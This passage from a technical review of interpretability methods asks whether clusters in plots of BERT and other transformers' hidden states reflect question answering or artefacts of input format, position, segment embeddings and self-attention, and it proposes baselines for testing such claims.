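Calling the clusters in the early phases topical also requires judging that the words in each group belong together. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how easily people find such patterns. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT-base without fine-tuning and kept the final hidden state of the CLS token. They then looked at the ten sentences from one collection with the highest values on a given coordinate of that state.

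The sentences from the website Quora that scored highest on coordinate 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In a collection of Wikipedia passages, the highest-scoring sentences began with a date, and in novels they described characters handling objects. Each pattern looked convincing until the researchers tried another collection, an effect they call the interpretability illusion.

Annotators judged whether sets of ten sentences had something in common, without knowing how the sentences had been selected. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets selected using a coordinate, 82% of those selected using a random direction and 14% of those drawn at random. The coordinates therefore looked no more meaningful than random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the annotators but mainly to the data, because similar sentences lie close together in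 BERT's space and each collection occupies its own region. As a result, sentences at the edge of a collection in almost any direction are likely to resemble each other.

The study concerns whole sentences, but the same reasoning applies to tokens. If words with related meanings are neighbours, a plot along almost any two directions may show topical groups, so finding them doesn't show that the model uses those directions. Projecting the tokens of the same text onto random directions would provide a baseline. A better test of the four phases would be to have annotators describe the groups without knowing the layer or the tokens' roles.

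Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis on several datasets. Van Aken and colleagues reported the same phases on three very different ones, but they observed them informally and knew what they were looking for. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some real regularities. For example, certain words became steadily more or less frequent along the same coordinate in all four of their collections.

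### Plots alongside probes and interventions

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (June 2026), Aiersilan gave language models questions paired with true or false answers and trained probes to tell which answers were true. For Llama-3.1-8B, on a set of questions with plausible false answers, the best linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.914 on new examples. A t-SNE plot of layer 14 showed true and false answers as distinct clusters, which Aiersilan describes as consistent with the probe's score.

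The plot adds little to the probe. It comes from the layer where one of the probes did best, and the width of a gap in a t-SNE plot doesn't show how distinct the groups are. The linear probe was 82.5% accurate, so it put nearly one answer in five on the wrong side of its boundary, more than one would expect with two distinct clusters. Aiersilan also divided the distance between the centres of the two groups by the spread within them at each layer. This ratio rose and then levelled off around the layers where the probes peaked. The ratio is better evidence than the plot because it doesn't depend on t-SNE, but neither the ratio nor the probe shows whether the model uses the information.

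Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, combined their plots with an intervention. They gave six-panel comic strips to Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model that processes images and text, and asked about one panel at a time. In PCA plots of the hidden state just before the answer, the six questions formed separate clusters in about layers 20 to 28, and the silhouette score peaked at layer 23. They don't say whether they computed the score from the plot or from the full space.

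They then tested the layers by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. The vector was the average difference in hidden states between prompts with and without an instruction to read the comic in reverse. Adding it at any one of layers 20 to 28 made the model count panels from the right instead of the left. Adding it at other layers had no effect. The silhouette peak was therefore within the range of layers where steering changed the answer.

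The clusters still didn't show how the model selects a panel. Gandikota and Bau made steering vectors for all 720 possible orders of the panels, and only the one for reverse order worked well, at 91.3% compared with about 40% for the others. They concluded that the model must select a panel in some other way and found 100 attention heads, out of 1,152, that attend to the panel in question. Forcing these heads to attend to a different panel made the model describe that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% for other heads chosen at random.

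The layers where information is clearest aren't always the ones where steering works best. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), probe accuracy on a 28-layer model rose until the last layer, but steering worked best in the middle-to-late layers and had almost no effect in the last three. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared two models with the same architecture but different training losses. In one, probe accuracy peaked at layer 8 while steering worked best at layers 5 to 7, and the other showed no such mismatch. A silhouette peak can therefore suggest where to intervene, but the effect still has to be tested by intervening.

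A direction found by PCA can pass such a test. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a PCA direction to the hidden states reliably changes the language in which several models write. Removing the direction left some information about language, so the direction is only part of how the models represent it.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret interventions on selected directions. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that these interventions can create interpretability illusions of their own. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers reasonable explanations, and that the reported cases result from how they trained and evaluated their method.

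A comparable experiment on BERT could use the question about the Broncos. Researchers would find the direction that separates "eight" from the context at layer 9, move the hidden state of "four" further along it, and check whether the model then answers "four". As a control, they would move "four" the same distance in random directions.

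## Clusters produced by the input format and the architecture

Tokens can form a cluster in the full 768-dimensional space, with a high silhouette score, for reasons unrelated to answering the question. Question and context tokens have different vectors before the first layer, and self-attention can bring the vectors of similar tokens closer together regardless of the task.

### Segment embeddings

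Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, worked out what happens to the segment embeddings as they pass through the layers. Each normalisation divides a hidden state by its standard deviation and multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain, so the final hidden state of token i can be written as

h_i = other terms + (g ⊙ seg) / s_i

Here seg is the segment embedding, g is the product of all the gains, s_i is the product of all the standard deviations, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The last term shifts all tokens of a segment in the same direction. But the other terms also depend on the segment, so the layers could cancel the shift.

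Mickus and colleagues gave BERT-large pairs of consecutive sentences and compared occurrences of the same word in the first and second sentences. At the last layer, the occurrences in one segment were systematically closer to their own mean than to the mean of the other segment. But this is true of any two groups with different means, because a group's mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to its members, so even a random split of the occurrences would give a difference in the same direction. The difference was smaller for frequent words, as one would expect if much of it came from averaging over few examples.

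Another of their tests gives better evidence. They summed the token vectors of each sentence and checked how well the cosine between two sums correlated with people's ratings of how related the sentences are. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.48 when BERT received the sentences separately and 0.36 when it received them together. On another, it fell from 0.59 to 0.37. The segment embeddings may explain part of this drop, but the joint input also gives the second sentence later positions and lets each sentence attend to the other.

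Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, measured how much of the starting vector survives. They split BERT-base's hidden states into the contributions of the input, the attention steps, the feed-forward steps and the learned constants. The share of a contribution t in a hidden state h is

(h · t) / |h|²

and the four shares add up to 1. The input, meaning the word, position and segment embeddings together, dominates at first but has a share of only 0.045 at the last layer. Little of the segment embedding therefore reaches the top directly.

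Even when the share is small, a shift common to all question tokens can separate them from the context in a plot if the larger contributions vary independently of segment. The formula also leaves out any part of t perpendicular to h, and it counts any segment information that attention and feed-forward steps pass on as their own contribution.

DistilBERT provides a more direct check because Sanh and colleagues removed its segment embeddings. Muttenthaler and colleagues still saw the question apart from the context in its plots, and report the same pattern in BERT, so segment embeddings are not necessary for this separation. DistilBERT could have learned the separation by imitating BERT's hidden states, but it was trained without the task of judging whether two passages belong together, so it probably had few two-segment examples to imitate. Position could still be the cause, because DistilBERT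 keeps the position embeddings.

### How long position signals last

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) trained a linear probe on each layer of BERT-base to predict a token's position in film-review sentences. The probes were almost perfectly accurate in the lowest three layers, and accuracy fell gradually in the layers above.

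Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, isolated the part of a hidden state that depends on position alone. For each position, they averaged the hidden states over thousands of texts and subtracted the overall mean. They then divided the size of this part along its strongest direction by the size of the full, centred hidden states along their own strongest direction. The table shows this ratio for BERT-base on web text. Layer 0 is the embeddings.

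| Layer | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size of the position part | 0.465 | 0.759 | 0.977 | 0.953 | 0.777 | 0.596 |

Variance is proportional to the square of these numbers. At layer 5, position alone produces variance along one direction equal to 95% of the hidden states' variance along their most variable direction. By layer 12, this falls to 36%. One axis of a PCA plot of many such texts at layer 5 would therefore mainly show position.

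The two studies are compatible because a model can stop distinguishing the 41st token from the 43rd and still encode that both come early in the text. The sentence clusters that van Aken and colleagues saw at layer 7 (layer 8 in the table) fit this explanation well.

Position might also explain van Aken and colleagues' third phase, in which the question tokens cluster with the supporting fact. The question comes first in the input, so the first sentence of the context is closest to it. That sentence is the supporting fact in both of their examples, so grouping by position would produce the same cluster as a search for the relevant sentence. Position also has its greatest influence in the middle layers and the third quarter, where they report this clustering.

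Position may explain why the question's tokens cluster with the first sentence, but Song and Zhong gave 512-token texts to a BERT model that hadn't been fine-tuned, and position probably produces less variance in a short puzzle. Changing "Emily is a wolf" to "Emily is a sheep" would test this explanation, because the answer would then come from "Sheep are afraid of wolves" instead of the first sentence, while every token would keep its position. If the question's tokens still cluster with the first sentence, position is the better explanation. More generally, researchers could subtract the average vector for each position before projecting the vectors into a plot. This should remove little topical information, because Song and Zhong found that the part of a vector that reflects position is nearly at right angles to the part that reflects the text's topic.

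Position embeddings may also produce BERT's largest outlier coordinate. Luo and colleagues found that coordinate 557 has the lowest value in 96.6% of BERT-base's hidden states, and that among the embeddings only the one for the first position has the same outlier. When they trained the related model RoBERTa without position embeddings, no such outlier appeared. However, that model had hardly learned to predict words, which may be why it had no outlier. Its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal version (lower is better). Because nearly all tokens have this outlier, it raises cosine similarities without separating the question from the context.

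### Position bias in the answers

A model can also use position to choose its answer. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on only the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage, about a third of the total. They then tested it on the normal development set. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Training data | Answer in first sentence | Answer in a later sentence | All questions |
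|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Only first-sentence answers | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| Only first-sentence answers, with correction | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

A random sample of the same size gave an F1 of 85.1 on all questions, so the drop to 37.5 comes from the position of the answers, not from the smaller number of examples. XLNet, which encodes the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, still fell to 45.3.

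For this correction, Ko and colleagues added a bonus with a learned weight to the log probabilities of tokens in the first sentence before computing the training loss. Learning where the answers were then reduced the loss by less. They removed the bonus at test time.

Ko and colleagues also compared the hidden states of the biased and ordinary models. At the last layer of the biased model, tokens near the start of the passage stayed more similar to their original word embeddings. The biased model's start scores correlated more strongly with this similarity, especially in the last few layers. They infer that the biased model relies on information from the first few words. The correlation could equally arise because start scores and similarity are both higher at the start of the passage.

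According to the loss argument, when the biased model confidently gives a correct answer, that answer should stand out at the top layer, as in an ordinary model. But the biased model has learned very little about finding the right sentence, so the last phase can't be used to distinguish a model that searches the whole text from one that looks only at its beginning.

The ordinary model does equally well whether the answer is in the first sentence or a later one. The position signals in its hidden states therefore don't noticeably bias its choice of sentence, even though they may dominate a plot of those states.

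### Clustering under self-attention

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, studied what self-attention does to tokens in a much simplified model. Every hidden state has length 1, so the tokens are points on a sphere. Layers become continuous time, and each token x_i moves along the sphere towards the weighted average

Σ_j w_ij x_j, where w_ij = exp(β x_i · x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i · x_k)

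The number β controls how much more weight a token gives to tokens similar to it. The query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and there is one attention head and no feed-forward network.

For example, suppose three tokens lie on a circle at 0°, 30° and 120°, with β = 4. The first token gives the second a weight of 0.37 and the third a weight of 0.002, so it moves towards the second. The second moves towards the first at a similar speed. The third gives 98% of its weight to itself and moves only about a ninth as fast as the first. The first two soon form a cluster, and the third joins them much later.

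In simulations with more tokens, the same two stages occur, with several clusters forming quickly and then merging slowly. In three or more dimensions, all tokens eventually gather at a single point from almost any starting arrangement. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) gives a condition for separate clusters to persist in a similar model. The tokens of each cluster must be more similar to one another than to any other cluster, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of dimensions grows. Attention between clusters then becomes exponentially small.

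Clusters can therefore form without any question, answer or training. Attention of this kind would also strengthen groups already present in the input, so question tokens that start out slightly more similar to one another than to the context's tokens would draw closer together.

BERT differs in important ways. Its learned matrices can make tokens attend to dissimilar tokens or can push tokens apart, its weights change from layer to layer, and it has only 12 or 24 layers. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, proves that the outcome depends on the value matrix. When that matrix is the identity, the rescaled tokens gather mostly at the corners of a polytope, and with another class of matrices they gather on at most three parallel planes. These results also assume fixed weights and unlimited time,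 and leave out the feed-forward network.

The trained model closest to this theory is ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. Geshkovski and colleagues ran one Wikipedia paragraph through its extra-large version and plotted the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens. The similarity approached 1 for more and more pairs over the model's 24 layers, and for even more pairs when they ran the same layer 48 times. They did not compare this with an untrained ALBERT, so the plot doesn't show whether the architecture or the training caused the clustering.

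### Trained and untrained models

*Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes that comparison for GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT on texts including a Wikipedia article, part of the Iliad and computer code. Its simplest measure is the share of token pairs with cosine similarity above 0.9.

| Model | Weights | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
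| ALBERT-base | untrained | 1.0 by about layer 3 |
| ALBERT-base, after its normal 12 layers | trained | about 0 |
| GPT-2 large | untrained | about 0.75 |
| GPT-2 large and XL | trained | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| GPT-2 small | trained | 0.87 to 0.97 |

Untrained ALBERT collapses almost at once on every text. The trained version collapses only when it runs for many more layers than it had in training. The post concludes that the architecture pulls tokens together and that training counteracts this.

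The results for ALBERT-base and GPT-2 large support this. GPT-2 small is harder to reconcile with it, since its tokens are closer together after training than those of the untrained large model, and the post has no untrained small model for comparison. The measure may be part of the reason, because it uses cosines without subtracting the mean, and Ethayarajh found that even random words have a similarity close to 1 in GPT-2's last layer. A high share can therefore reflect one offset common to all tokens instead of separate clusters.

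The post looks for separate clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions without needing the number of clusters in advance. It found clusters in both trained and untrained models. Untrained ALBERT formed many short-lived clusters before everything merged, while the trained model settled into several that lasted. The minimum cluster size was two tokens, so clusters were easy to find because a single close pair counted as one.

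These are informal experiments on a forum. They include no untrained BERT and no model fine-tuned for question answering, so they can't show how much of the clustering that van Aken and colleagues found would also appear in an untrained BERT. They do show that tokens can be close together without any training. The lasting groups are a better sign of learning, but they could come from learning to predict words rather than learning to answer questions.

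Clusters alone are therefore weak evidence about question answering. Clusters that match the tokens' roles are better evidence, but how much better depends on the role. The input already marks the question through position and segment. It marks a sentence in the context more weakly, through neighbouring positions and any words the sentence shares with the question. Nothing in the starting vectors marks the answer, so an answer cluster in the lower or middle layers would be the most informative match. An answer cluster at the top layer would be less informative, because the training loss should produce one there anyway.

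### Baselines for a sound test

Five comparisons would show what the input format and the architecture leave unexplained about a cluster. Each should use the same texts and measure of separation as the main result.

| Compare with | What stays the same | If the cluster appears there too |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding layer | Words, positions and segments | The input is enough to produce it |
| Untrained weights | Input and architecture | It requires no learning |
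| The model before fine-tuning | Input, architecture and pre-training | It requires no training on questions |
| Shuffled role labels | All hidden states | It is not specific to the answer |
| Another question on the same context | The context and the model | It does not depend on the question |

The first comparison takes almost no extra work, because the program that saves the hidden states can also save the embeddings. The third would be particularly useful for the early and middle phases. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning on SQuAD has little effect on how the lower layers represent ordinary sentences, so many of the clusters in those layers may already exist in pre-trained BERT.

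Neighbouring tokens tend to be similar, so shuffling should move the answer label as a block. McCormick's context has 58 tokens, which gives 57 possible two-token spans. If "340 ##m" is more separate than the other 56, a randomly placed label would have a 1 in 57 (1.8%) chance of landing on the most separate span. A separate check should cover the other numbers in the text, since "340M" could stand out just for being a number.

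The last comparison deals with this problem by changing one word of the question, "parameters", to "layers". The same context also contains the answer, "24", to the new question, "How many layers does BERT-large have?" Both questions have the same number of tokens, so every context token starts with the same vector in both inputs. Any later difference between their vectors must come from the changed word.

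Suppose we measure the distance from the average hidden state of each answer to the average of the remaining context. The distances below are invented.

| Layer | "340M", question about parameters | "340M", question about layers | "24", question about parameters | "24", question about layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Top | 20 | 13 | 12 | 19 |

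A plot of the original question would show "340M" 20 units from the context at the top layer. But 13 of those units remain when it is the wrong answer. The effect of the question is the average gain each number makes by being the correct answer:

((20 − 13) + (19 − 12)) / 2 = 7

Both numbers move away from the context between the embeddings and the middle layer, but the effect of the question in the middle layer is zero. On a plot, that movement could be mistaken for an early stage of finding the answer. Running both questions through the model before fine-tuning would show how much of the 7 comes from training on SQuAD.

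One pair of questions is weak evidence, but SQuAD has several questions for most paragraphs, so researchers can compare many pairs. If two questions differ in length, researchers can give the context the same position numbers in both inputs.
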